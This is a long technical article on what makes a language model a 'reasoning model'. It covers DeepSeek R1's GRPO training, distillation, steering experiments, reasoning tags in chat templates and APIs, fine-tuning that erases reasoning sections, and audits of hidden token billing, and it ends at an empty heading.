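Guo and colleagues' paper on R1 describes an especially pure version of this procedure. They started from V3-Base, which had learned only to predict text, and gave it a short template with instructions to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. They then repeatedly sampled responses, scored them for correct answers and for keeping to the format, and updated the weights. The resulting model, R1-Zero, had no worked examples to imitate at this stage, yet its score on the 2024 AIME,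 a qualifying exam for the mathematical olympiad, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer as training went on, although length was not rewarded.

R1-Zero puts its reasoning in a separate section because DeepSeek's format score rewarded it for doing so. Its output format and training history are therefore not independent evidence for classing it as a reasoning model.

To turn scores into weight updates, DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times (16 in R1-Zero's case), and GRPO compares each response with the rest of its group. If the responses receive rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

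$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose the question is the one about Peyton's week, where the correct total is 17 hours. Leaving out the format score, a response that reaches 17 gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. In general, when a share $p$ of the responses is correct, the two advantages are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

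| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of a correct one | Advantage of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | (none) |

Rare successes and rare failures both have a large effect on training. If the model always succeeds or always fails on a question, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from it. Developers therefore need problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model at its current stage.

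The update raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. If $\rho_i$ is the new probability of response $i$ divided by its old probability, the quantity to maximise is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D$$

The clipping removes the incentive to change a response's probability too far in one step. The last term, with a small weight $\beta$, penalises the distance $D$ between the model and a reference copy. Every token in a response shares the same advantage, so if a response reaches 17 after a mistake and a correction, the update reinforces both.

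R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. The R1 that DeepSeek released went through a longer process:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of long, readable working.
2. It applied reinforcement learning with checked answers, adding a reward for staying in one language.
3. It sampled many responses from the resulting model and kept the good ones. It then fine-tuned on about 600,000 of these reasoning examples and 200,000 others, on tasks such as writing and translation.
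4. It applied reinforcement learning again, with checks for problems that had known answers and preference models for the rest.

Shorter versions of this recipe are now common. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the usual practice as fine-tuning on long chains of thought followed by RLVR.

### Copying another model's working

DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models in a much simpler way. It fine-tuned six existing models from the Qwen and Llama families on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. As in pretraining, each model learns to predict the next token, but in text that a larger teacher model generated, including phrases such as "wait, let me check that". The smaller model never attempts a problem during this training, and no program checks its answers.

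Distillation can work better than applying reinforcement learning directly. In its original report on R1, DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. The distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%. A criterion that required reinforcement learning would exclude the higher-scoring model, even though DeepSeek released it under R1's name and it writes out the same kind of working.

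Because distillation is so effective, companies have a commercial reason to hide their models' reasoning. Pachocki says OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought mainly to protect it from pressure to look acceptable, so that researchers could keep using it to monitor the model. He gives the commercial reason as secondary.

Bhaskar and colleagues also could not obtain the chain of thought of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they asked it to write a simulated thinking trace before its response, and fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on the result. Those models therefore learned their reasoning sections from text that Gemini had written as part of an ordinary answer. The traces still improved performance, with the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaging 11.5 on three chat tests when it used thinking, compared with 7.1 for a version trained without them.

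### Chat models with the same training

Developers use the same methods on models that they do not call reasoning models, which is the harder problem for a training criterion. V3, the non-reasoning model in the best-known pair, is an example. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 describes using an internal version of R1 to generate responses to mathematics, code and logic problems, then fine-tuning V3 on them. DeepSeek wanted R1's accuracy without its length, so it selected responses that were both correct and concise. It then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, using rule-based checks wherever a question had a definite answer.

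Several releases from 2025 raise the same difficulty. When DeepSeek updated V3 in March (V3-0324), it credited the model's better reasoning to reinforcement learning techniques from R1's training. The model's AIME score rose from 39.6% to 59.4%, but DeepSeek still recommended it for less complex tasks and R1 for the rest. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July, closely follows V3's network design. Moonshot reported training it by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes, including mathematics and code, but described the Instruct version as a "reflex-grade" model without long thinking.

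Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, from the same month, is the hardest of these to classify. Alibaba released it as a purely non-thinking model, but it scored 70.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 24.7% for the previous version with thinking turned off. The model card lists better reasoning among the improvements but doesn't explain what produced it.

Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments help separate the effect of thinking from that of the training algorithm. For each thinking model, they trained a counterpart with the same prompts, preference model and reinforcement learning algorithm. The only difference was that the counterpart responded without thinking first. When both models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and were trained with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, the thinking model averaged 44.0 on the three chat tests and the counterpart averaged 35.8. GRPO cannot be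 what makes a model a reasoning model, because both were trained with it.

Checked answers can't identify reasoning models either. The thinking models in this study learned from everyday user requests, most of which have no single correct answer, and a preference model scored the results. In some runs the researchers skipped the fine-tuning on Gemini's traces and used a fixed instruction to get the two-part format. The thinking models from these runs still beat their twins on the chat tests, by 5.8 points for Llama and 5.5 for Qwen. Hardly anyone would accept the result of a strict RLVR criterion, which would class these models and every R1-Distill model as non-reasoning models, but V3 and Kimi K2 as reasoning models.

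The thinking models share a more specific trait: their developers trained them, by whatever method, to routinely write working before the answer. This version of the criterion classifies R1, R1-Distill and Bhaskar and colleagues' twins correctly, and it probably excludes V3, since DeepSeek selected V3's examples for brevity. But applying it requires knowing what the training responses looked like, and very few developers publish those. Alibaba may have trained Qwen3-Instruct-2507 on long working and left out the tags, or long answers may have emerged as a side effect of rewards for accuracy, and the model card doesn't establish which.

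### Steering a base model

A more ambitious approach is to look inside the network for what the training changed. Venhoff and colleagues did this for nine reasoning models and their base models. Four came from Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project that applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Four were R1-Distill models, and the ninth was QwQ-32B.

The researchers first sorted each reasoning model's sentences into types of step. They had in mind steps such as checking an intermediate result, backtracking and setting a subgoal. They recorded the model's internal activity while it wrote, averaged this over each sentence, and trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to describe each average with a few features. They settled on 5 to 15 features per model, and another language model described what the sentences that activated each one had in common.

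Next, they tried to make the base model take the same steps. For each type of step, they trained one vector to add to the base model's activity, a little over a third of the way through its layers. The training adjusted the vector until the base model became more likely to produce the token the reasoning model would have chosen. The base model's weights did not change.

Finally, they combined the two models into a hybrid. Both models read the same text and predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid keeps that token. If they disagree, the reasoning model's internal activity indicates which type of step should come next, the software adds the matching vector to the base model, and the base model chooses the token. Venhoff and colleagues then measured how far the hybrid closed the gap in accuracy:

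$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

On MATH500, the base model scored 61.1%, the reasoning model Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 95.8%, and the hybrid scored 81.8%. The hybrid therefore closed 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap between the base and reasoning models, or about 60%. For R1-Distill-32B, which was built on the same base model, the hybrid scored only 66.4% and closed about 15% of the gap.

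Across three sets of mathematics problems, average recovery was 76% for the reinforcement learning models and 11% for the distilled ones. The 11% figure seems to include QwQ-32B; the four R1-Distill models alone average about 8%. With the reinforcement learning models, the hybrid needed steering on only 5% to 12% of tokens.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it could already carry out, while distillation teaches it new ones. Pachocki similarly describes OpenAI's early work as unlocking pretrained models' ability to form chains of thought. If this is right, reinforcement learning changes what a model tends to do more than what it can do. The reasoning label would also cover two kinds of model that reach similar scores through different internal mechanisms.

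Some checks support the method. On two of the reinforcement learning pairs, the full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap, but choosing the type of step at random cut this to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones of the same size made the hybrid worse than the base model alone. The trained vectors evidently carry information about particular kinds of step.

The paper's title still claims more than the experiment can establish. The reasoning model runs throughout and flags every point at which the base model is about to make a different choice, so the base model gets a great deal of help from the model whose contribution is in question. All four reinforcement learning models also come from one project and one family of base models, Qwen2.5, so the result may not carry over to others. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their types of step lean towards mathematics,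 and that recovery could be low for distilled models because the right vectors were not found.

QwQ-32B may be the most informative case for commercial models. Its training, like R1's, combined fine-tuning on reasoning examples with reinforcement learning, and the hybrid recovered only about 20% of QwQ's gap. Developers who use this usual combination are probably producing models more like QwQ than like Open-Reasoner-Zero.

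### How much developers disclose

Every version of the training criterion needs information that only the developer has, and developers differ widely in how much they give away.

| | OLMo 3.1 Think | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | public | public | closed |
| Architecture | public | public | depth within a factor of two of GPT-4 |
| Training data | public | described in outline | broad categories and size ranges |
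| Training for reasoning | code and data public | recipe published | "through reinforcement learning" |

Young describes the OLMo models as fully open, with public data, code and weights. An evaluator can therefore check whether the training examples for OLMo 3.1 Think contain long reasoning before the answer. For R1, an evaluator has to rely on DeepSeek's description of the training examples, though the published training method is detailed enough that other groups have imitated it.

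The system card for Astra describes reasoning training in one short paragraph. That paragraph covers OpenAI's reasoning models in general, and the GPT-5 system card from August 2025 used almost the same words. An evaluator who sorts OpenAI's models by training is in practice relying on OpenAI's description, which only restates the label at greater length.

European law has led to a second document, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It lists more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, the highest range on the form. OpenAI states in it that Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model. It names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic training data, and adds that other specialised models may have generated examples for purposes including reasoning. Astra therefore learned partly from the outputs of earlier models, as V3 did. The form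 covers the content of the data but not the training method, so an evaluator can't use it to determine how much of Astra's reasoning came from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning.

Google and Anthropic have been similarly brief. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, Google named the general type of network, a mixture of experts, and said it used reinforcement learning to train the models to use extra computation for thinking. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from the same year, lists training methods that could equally be used for an ordinary chat model: human feedback, training based on a written set of principles, and training in character traits.

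The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, suggests that disclosure is getting worse. The average company scored 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data and computing power were among the topics companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Papers can disagree about how a model was trained even when that information has been published. Young says QwQ-32B was trained by reinforcement learning alone, whereas Venhoff and colleagues describe fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Young also gives R1's training as "GRPO+RL", which names reinforcement learning twice and omits both rounds of fine-tuning. Neither slip would move a model out of the reasoning group, but both would matter when separating models trained by reinforcement learning from those that first learned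 to imitate written working, which is where Venhoff and colleagues found the largest internal difference.

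## How the reasoning section is marked in templates and APIs

Most developers keep their training histories private, but anyone who calls a model can see its output. The chess study's format rule (a separate space for thinking) is therefore much easier to apply than a training criterion. An evaluator still has to find where the reasoning section ends and the answer begins. Developers mark this boundary in several ways, and some of the marks never appear in the output.

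### Where chat templates put the tags

A language model continues a single sequence of tokens, so software must first convert each conversation into one. The software follows a chat template, a text pattern that developers usually publish with the model's weights. The template adds markers for the start and end of each turn, and can also add reasoning markers.

Many open-weight models mark their reasoning with a pair of tags. The opening tag is the word "think" in angle brackets, and the closing tag has a slash before the word. Below, OPEN and CLOSE stand for these two tags. With reasoning turned on, the full sequence for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B consists of these pieces:

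| Order | Piece | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that opens the user's turn | template |
| 2 | the user's message | user |
| 3 | marker that ends the turn | template |
| 4 | marker that opens the assistant's turn | template |
| 5 | OPEN | model |
| 6 | the working, $r$ | model |
| 7 | CLOSE | model |
| 8 | the answer, $y$ | model |

Pieces 1 to 4 form the prompt. The software runs the model from there and returns whatever the model adds.

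Other templates add some of the later pieces themselves. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) contrasts Qwen3-8B with Ai2's Olmo-3-7B, whose template puts OPEN at the end of the prompt to encourage reasoning in every response. The full sequence has the same structure as before, but the model's output starts after OPEN, so it contains CLOSE but not OPEN.

A template can also turn reasoning off. *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the Qwen3 template with thinking turned off. That template ends the prompt with OPEN, a blank line and CLOSE. This gives the model a finished, empty reasoning section, so it goes straight to the answer. The paper's prompts still asked for step-by-step thinking, so any working went into the answer section. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* describes a shorter method in DwarfStar, a program for running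 DeepSeek models. DwarfStar ends the prompt with OPEN to turn thinking on and with CLOSE alone to turn it off.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use named channels instead of think tags. The model writes a marker for the "analysis" channel, then its reasoning, then an end marker. It then starts a new message in the "final" channel for the answer. The markers are special tokens, but the reasoning between them is ordinary text. The template doesn't set the channel in advance, so the model can go straight to "final". Google's gemma-4 models have a similar "thought" channel, according to Daslang's *dasLLAMA-10*, a tutorial for software that runs open-weight models.

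| Variant | Reasoning marks at the end of the prompt | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Model opens (Qwen3, thinking on) | none | OPEN, $r$, CLOSE, $y$ |
| Template opens (Olmo-3-7B) | OPEN | $r$, CLOSE, $y$ |
| Template opens and closes (Qwen3, thinking off) | OPEN, CLOSE | $y$ |
| Template closes (DwarfStar, thinking off) | CLOSE | $y$ |
| Channels (gpt-oss) | none | analysis marker, $r$, end marker, final marker, $y$ |

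The wording of the tags probably doesn't matter much. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of their model OpenThinker-7B, one with R1's think tags and one with longer tags from the Sky-T1 project, which mark the beginning and end of a "thought".

| Test | Sky-T1 tags | R1 tags |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 31.3 | 32.7 |
| AIME 2025, part I | 28.0 | 22.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0 | 72.5 |
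| MATH500 | 84.4 | 83.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.9 | 43.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 41.8 | 33.6 |

Guha and colleagues call the results roughly equivalent, which is fair for four of the six tests. The AIME 2025 gap comes from very few questions, but the 8.2-point drop on LiveCodeBench is harder to dismiss because that test has 511 problems. The drop could still be chance variation between training runs, and there is no obvious reason the tags would affect only code.

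### What commercial APIs return

Customers of commercial models rarely see any tags, because the provider's software splits the output before returning it. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave the US law school admission test to eight reasoning models and grouped them by how they expose their working. Ku found five mechanisms:

1. GPT-5 returns only a summary of its reasoning, and the reasoning tokens then drop out of the context.
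2. Claude Opus 4 returns thinking blocks alongside its text blocks, with an encrypted signature that carries the full reasoning into later turns.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro returns summarised thoughts in parts of the response marked `thought=true`.
4. DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking return their full working in a field called `reasoning_content`, separate from the answer in `content`.
5. QwQ-32B and two R1-Distill models write the tags and the full working directly into the output.

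The mechanisms for marking reasoning depend more on the serving software than on the networks, although Ku describes them as architecturally distinct. R1 writes tags around its reasoning, and the R1-Distill models learned to do the same by imitating it. DeepSeek's API removes the tags and returns the reasoning in a separate field. Anyone who downloads R1 and runs it without such software gets the tags in the output, as with QwQ-32B.

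Providers also have different rules about sending a model's earlier reasoning back in later turns. DeepSeek requires callers to remove R1's reasoning field before the next request, while Moonshot requires them to keep Kimi's.

The table below shows what the four large providers return. The OpenAI row is based on OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide for GPT-5.5. The Anthropic row is based on Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The Google and DeepSeek rows rely on Ku's descriptions of older models, so their newer models may differ. Google's pricing rule comes from a quotation in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025).

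| Provider | Where the reasoning goes | Text returned | Token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | `reasoning` item, separate from the `message` item | none by default, summary on request | `reasoning_tokens`, part of the output total |
| Anthropic (Claude 5 and later) | `thinking` block, before the `text` block | none by default, summary on request | part of billed output, even when hidden |
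| Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | parts marked `thought=true` | summary | price covers output tokens plus thinking tokens |
| DeepSeek (R1) | `reasoning_content` field | full text | the caller can count the returned text |

OpenAI's guide shows a response with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens. The customer pays for all of them but can read at most 162, about 14%. The guide also shows a one-sentence answer to a question about the capital of France, along with a summary of the model's reasoning. The summary describes a plan to keep the reply brief and perhaps add a hint of the city's charm.

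Anthropic's documentation has a similar example, in which Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The thinking block shows three divisions and the result, 21, and the text block then gives the answer. The thinking block contains this summary of the reasoning only because the caller requested it. By default, newer Claude models return the thinking block with an empty text field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. An evaluator who checks this field for text would wrongly conclude that the model had not reasoned.

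Checking for the thinking block itself works better, though not perfectly. Claude can skip thinking on an easy request, which leaves the response without a thinking block. In agent tasks, some models also use thinking blocks for short progress updates between tool calls. One response is therefore not enough to classify a model.

When a summary of the reasoning is available, a separate model writes it, so its length and style reveal little about the original reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* states that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary. A study comparing their reasoning text would therefore compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own reasoning with another model's summary of Claude 4's.

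### Splitting an output into reasoning and answer

For open-weight models, an evaluator can separate the two sections as follows:

1. Collect the output with its special tokens intact, the end of the prompt after the template has filled it in, and the reason generation stopped.
2. Look at the assistant's turn at the end of the prompt. If it contains OPEN but not CLOSE, the output begins inside the reasoning section, so go to step 4. If it ends with CLOSE, reasoning is off and the output is all answer, unless the model opens a new section.
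3. If the prompt has no reasoning marks, check whether the output starts with OPEN or an analysis marker. If it has neither, record the reasoning section as missing and treat the whole output as answer.
4. Find the first CLOSE or, for gpt-oss, the switch to the final channel. Everything before it is reasoning and everything after it is answer.
5. If the reasoning section never closes, treat all of the text as reasoning, leave the answer blank and record the output as truncated.
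6. If the section closes but contains only spaces or blank lines, record it as empty. Otherwise record it as valid.

Suppose the question is again how many hours Peyton's plans take in total. The procedure gives these results on some invented outputs:

| Variant | Marks in the prompt | Output | Reasoning | Answer | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model opens | none | OPEN 1 + 9 + 0.5 + 4.5 + 2 = 17 CLOSE 17 hours | the sum | 17 hours | valid |
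| Template opens | OPEN | 1 + 9 + 0.5 + 4.5 + 2 = 17 CLOSE 17 hours | the sum | 17 hours | valid |
| Template opens and closes | OPEN, CLOSE | 17 hours | none | 17 hours | reasoning off |
| Template closes | CLOSE | 17 hours | none | 17 hours | reasoning off |
| Channels | none | ANALYSIS 1 + 9 + 0.5 + 4.5 + 2 = 17 END FINAL 17 hours | the sum | 17 hours | valid |
| Template opens, output cut short | OPEN | 1 + 9 + 0.5 | 1 + 9 + 0.5 | none | truncated |

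With reasoning off, the complete answer "17 hours" comes back without tags. The unfinished working "1 + 9 + 0.5" also has none, so a reader can tell only from the prompt which output is the answer and which is working.

### How serving software misfiles reasoning

Software that sees only the output will sometimes fail to separate the reasoning from the answer. If it expects both tags, it will treat everything from Olmo-3-7B as the answer, because the template has already written OPEN in the prompt and the output doesn't contain it. Software that splits at CLOSE handles Olmo-3-7B correctly unless the model runs out of tokens before writing CLOSE, in which case the software passes on the unfinished reasoning as the answer. A grader that takes the last number in the answer would read Peyton's total as 0.5 hours.

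Daslang's software avoids this error by tracking whether a section is open and treating any unclosed section as reasoning. It also holds back incomplete tags during streaming. But if it doesn't recognise a new model's reasoning tags, it passes everything through as answer, and an evaluator who relied on it would see no reasoning section.

How often a model fails to close its reasoning section can depend on the server's workload. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) had several open-weight models label passages of text. When the software handled one request at a time, at most 0.13% of responses in any test condition left the reasoning section unclosed. With 64 requests at a time, the rate reached 5.5% in the worst condition.

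GPT-5.5 can write visible updates before it has finished, and OpenAI's guide advises developers to label these as commentary. If an application drops the label, the system can treat an update as the final answer. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 occasionally puts internal tags in its visible output when thinking is turned off.

An API can also return a blank response, as happens when GPT-5.5 uses up its token limit while reasoning. The customer still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI suggests setting aside at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first. If an evaluator sets a much lower limit and counts blank responses as wrong, the model's score partly reflects that limit.

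### Fine-tuning can remove the reasoning section

A model can also stop writing a reasoning section. Twist and colleagues studied this in May 2026 with ThinkPack, a free Python package they wrote for the purpose. ThinkPack identifies a model's reasoning format from its tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) and its chat template, then records each reasoning section as valid, empty, missing or truncated. It also handles outputs that contain only a closing tag. Its labels matched the researchers' own on all 100 outputs they labelled by hand.

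Researchers fine-tuned four small reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each training response gave an explanation and then an answer, with no separate reasoning section. This is common because most organisations that adapt a model have examples of good answers but no reasoning to go with them. The researchers then tested each model on 256 chemistry questions, 256 GSM8K questions and 256 coding problems.

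The chemistry results below use each model's default training format. Qwen3-8B's default puts an empty reasoning section in each training response, while the other models' defaults leave out the reasoning tags.

| Model | Valid reasoning before | Valid reasoning after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 54.1% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57.4% | 0.2% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
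| Nemotron-7B | 73.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% | 53.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 83.6% | 59.2% | 23.8% | 19.9% |

Qwen3-8B, Llama-R1-8B and Nemotron-7B got much better at chemistry questions while almost completely losing their reasoning sections. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed the loss. After 400 of the 2,000 training steps, Qwen3-8B wrote valid reasoning in only about 10% of its chemistry responses, and by step 700 it wrote none.

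Small formatting choices in the training responses had large effects on whether models kept producing valid reasoning. After training on responses with an empty reasoning section instead of no tags, Llama-R1-8B still produced valid reasoning in 71% of its chemistry responses. Qwen3-8B produced no valid reasoning in chemistry with either format, but on GSM8K it did so in 96% of responses when the tags were left out and 60% when the section was empty.

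If models are sorted by output format, the same model can be classed as a reasoning model on one test and a non-reasoning model on another. After fine-tuning in its default format, Qwen3-8B wrote valid reasoning on 92% of coding problems but on none of the chemistry questions, with the same weights and settings. Even before fine-tuning, Llama-R1-8B left out the reasoning section in 42.6% of its chemistry responses. Classifying models by format therefore requires a large sample, several kinds of task and a threshold for how often the section must appear.

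Twist and colleagues also report accuracy among responses with valid reasoning. If $v$ is the share of responses with valid reasoning, $a_v$ the accuracy of those responses and $a_u$ the accuracy of the rest, then overall accuracy is

$$a = v\,a_v + (1 - v)\,a_u$$

On GSM8K, fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy from 95.3% to 79.5%, but the responses that still had valid reasoning were 98.4% correct. Twist and colleagues suggest that the loss of valid reasoning contributed to the fall. The breakdown of the failures points more narrowly to truncation. After fine-tuning, 60.2% of responses had valid reasoning, 21.7% had an empty reasoning section and 18.2% were truncated. The valid responses contributed $0.602 \times 98.4 \approx 59.2$ points of the 79.5, which leaves about 20.3 points. Truncated responses were all wrong before fine-tuning. If they still were afterwards, the responses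 with an empty section must have been about 93% correct.

Unfinished responses would then account for nearly all of the drop in accuracy, and skipping the reasoning section would have lowered accuracy very little. The model may have skipped that section mainly on easier problems. It may also have put its reasoning in the answer section, since the chemistry examples had trained it to write explanations there.

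The researchers tried three remedies. The first left the empty reasoning section out of the calculation that updates the weights, so training no longer rewarded the model for writing nothing. This kept valid reasoning in 81.4% of Qwen3-8B's chemistry responses, though accuracy reached only 42.8%. The second left out the prompt as well, so only the answer counted, and the results were similar (83.0% valid reasoning and 45.1% accuracy). The third added reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to the training examples, which gave 99.2% valid reasoning and 50.8% accuracy.

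After training on GPT-5-mini's reasoning, Olmo-3-7B's share of valid reasoning on GSM8K fell to 22%. Nearly all the other responses ended before the reasoning section closed, although in a follow-up check none had reached the token limit. Olmo-3-7B's template always opens a reasoning section, so some of these responses could be complete answers written inside it, which ThinkPack would record as truncated reasoning. However, most of the training examples had closing tags, which weakens this explanation.

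### What the tags are evidence of

GPT-5-mini's part in the experiment also shows how easily a prompt can get a model to produce tags. Twist and colleagues gave it each question with its answer and asked it to write the steps between a named pair of tags. It produced a usable section for 1,915 of the 2,674 examples on the first try, and a second try raised the total to 2,408. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, but its own reasoning stayed hidden. The tagged text was part of its answer, like the simulated traces that Bhaskar and colleagues got from Gemini.

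A conventional model can also put its reasoning between tags when instructed to. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a prompt that asks for reasoning between "Thinking" tags and a reply between "Answer" tags, then measures how many outputs follow the format. An evaluator who finds tags should therefore check the prompt and template first. If neither mentions tags, the model must have learned to write them in training. The tags don't show whether it learned this from reinforcement learning or by copying another model's outputs.

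The closing tag may also come from outside the model. Daslang's software lets a server limit how many tokens a model uses for reasoning. When the model reaches the limit, the server inserts the closing tag. For some models, it first inserts a sentence about limited time. The output then looks like a completed reasoning section, even though the model had not finished reasoning.

Reasoning tags can also contain little or no reasoning. Guha and colleagues tested an Nvidia model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, with reasoning turned off, and 1,681 of its 3,127 responses still began with the opening tag. It scored 2.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 45.3% with reasoning on, so the tag alone did not mean that a response contained much useful reasoning. In *Post-Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B had its thinking mode on, but an instruction to answer without reasoning led it to leave its reasoning section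 empty on 78% of problems from the AMC 8, a school mathematics competition.

A full reasoning section also doesn't mean that the reasoning is good. In Ku's study, R1 and the two R1-Distill models wrote their working in the same format, but on the 77 questions of the most recent published test, R1 answered 98.7% correctly and the distilled models answered 55.8% and 53.2%. Guessing among the five choices would give about 20%. The format rule correctly groups all three by how they respond, but the group would mislead readers who took it as a measure of ability.

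### Checking hidden token counts

When a provider hides the reasoning section, customers have no independent way to check the token count on the bill. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls this problem token inflation. In its simplest form, a provider reports more hidden tokens than the model generated. *CoIn* (2025) adds that a provider could also pad the reasoning with text that takes little compute to generate. *IMMACULATE* (2026) notes that a false count cannot be detected from the answer. None of this shows that any provider has inflated its token counts.

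Researchers have proposed several ways to audit hidden token counts. In CoIn, the provider commits to a digital fingerprint of the hidden tokens, and an outside auditor checks the count and whether samples of the text are relevant to the answer. In tests, it detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* instead trains a model to predict how much reasoning a question and its answer should require. This method would flag only counts that look implausible.

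*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both of these audits and a third, and found that a dishonest provider could pass all of them because it controls the evidence the auditor sees. Publishing the reasoning would help, but it would not show how many tokens the model generated, since different token sequences can produce the same text.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and Zhu, November 2026) presents the newest proposal, TokenProv. It ties each charge to a signed receipt from the provider, who can back this up with secure hardware or with a proof generated later, during an audit. In tests on five models, the version with signed receipts ran at 94% to 107% of normal speed, so slowdown need not be a serious obstacle. The guarantee still depends on the receipts being authentic, and providers would have to agree to issue them.

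This uncertainty is a fairly small problem for classifying models, because an evaluator only needs to know whether a model generates reasoning tokens at all. An inflated count would not change that unless the provider had invented the whole reasoning section. The uncertainty matters more when a study compares how much different models reason. For example, the chess study's tokens-per-move figure for o4-mini depends on OpenAI's own count.

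## Modes, effort settings and defaults

The same weights can produce a reasoning section for one request and omit it for the next, depending on the caller's settings. The chess study therefore entered Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, once in the reasoning group and once in the non-reasoning group. Most large developers now sell models that let the caller turn reasoning on or off or adjust the amount, so an evaluator often has to classify a checkpoint together with its settings.

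### From separate products to one switch

In late 2024, OpenAI customers decided whether a model would reason by choosing between GPT-4o and o1. Anthropic put both modes in one model in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it called a hybrid reasoning model. The model answered directly unless the caller turned thinking on and set a token budget for it. Anthropic argued that reasoning should be a capability of a general model, not a separate product.

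Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released that April, also had both modes in one checkpoint. Callers could switch thinking off through the chat template or with a short command in a message. Three months later, Alibaba dropped the hybrid design and began releasing separate Instruct and Thinking checkpoints, saying that training them separately would give the best quality. This suggests that the two modes had interfered with each other, though the new checkpoints probably differed from the old ones in other ways too.

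OpenAI tried a third arrangement in August 2025 with GPT-5. In ChatGPT, the name covered a fast model that succeeded GPT-4o, a reasoning model that succeeded o3, and a router that sent each message to one of the two. The routing depended on the difficulty of the request, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported a few days later that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%.

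A router is harder to classify than a switch, because it could send two messages to "GPT-5" in ChatGPT to different checkpoints. Anyone who tested GPT-5 through ChatGPT measured a mixture of a reasoning model and a conventional one, in proportions that depended on the questions. Developers using the API chose the checkpoint themselves.

Since then, developers have mostly moved from on/off switches to graded settings. Google controlled thinking in Gemini 2.5 with a token budget, then replaced it with levels in Gemini 3. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) describes these levels as relative guidelines, not guaranteed token counts. In July 2026, Raschka counted five or six effort settings for each of the three sizes of GPT-5.6. Consumer apps have also adopted graded settings. In October, Gemini's low, medium and high settings replaced a single "Extended Thinking"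 option, according to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026).

### Which models still accept "off"

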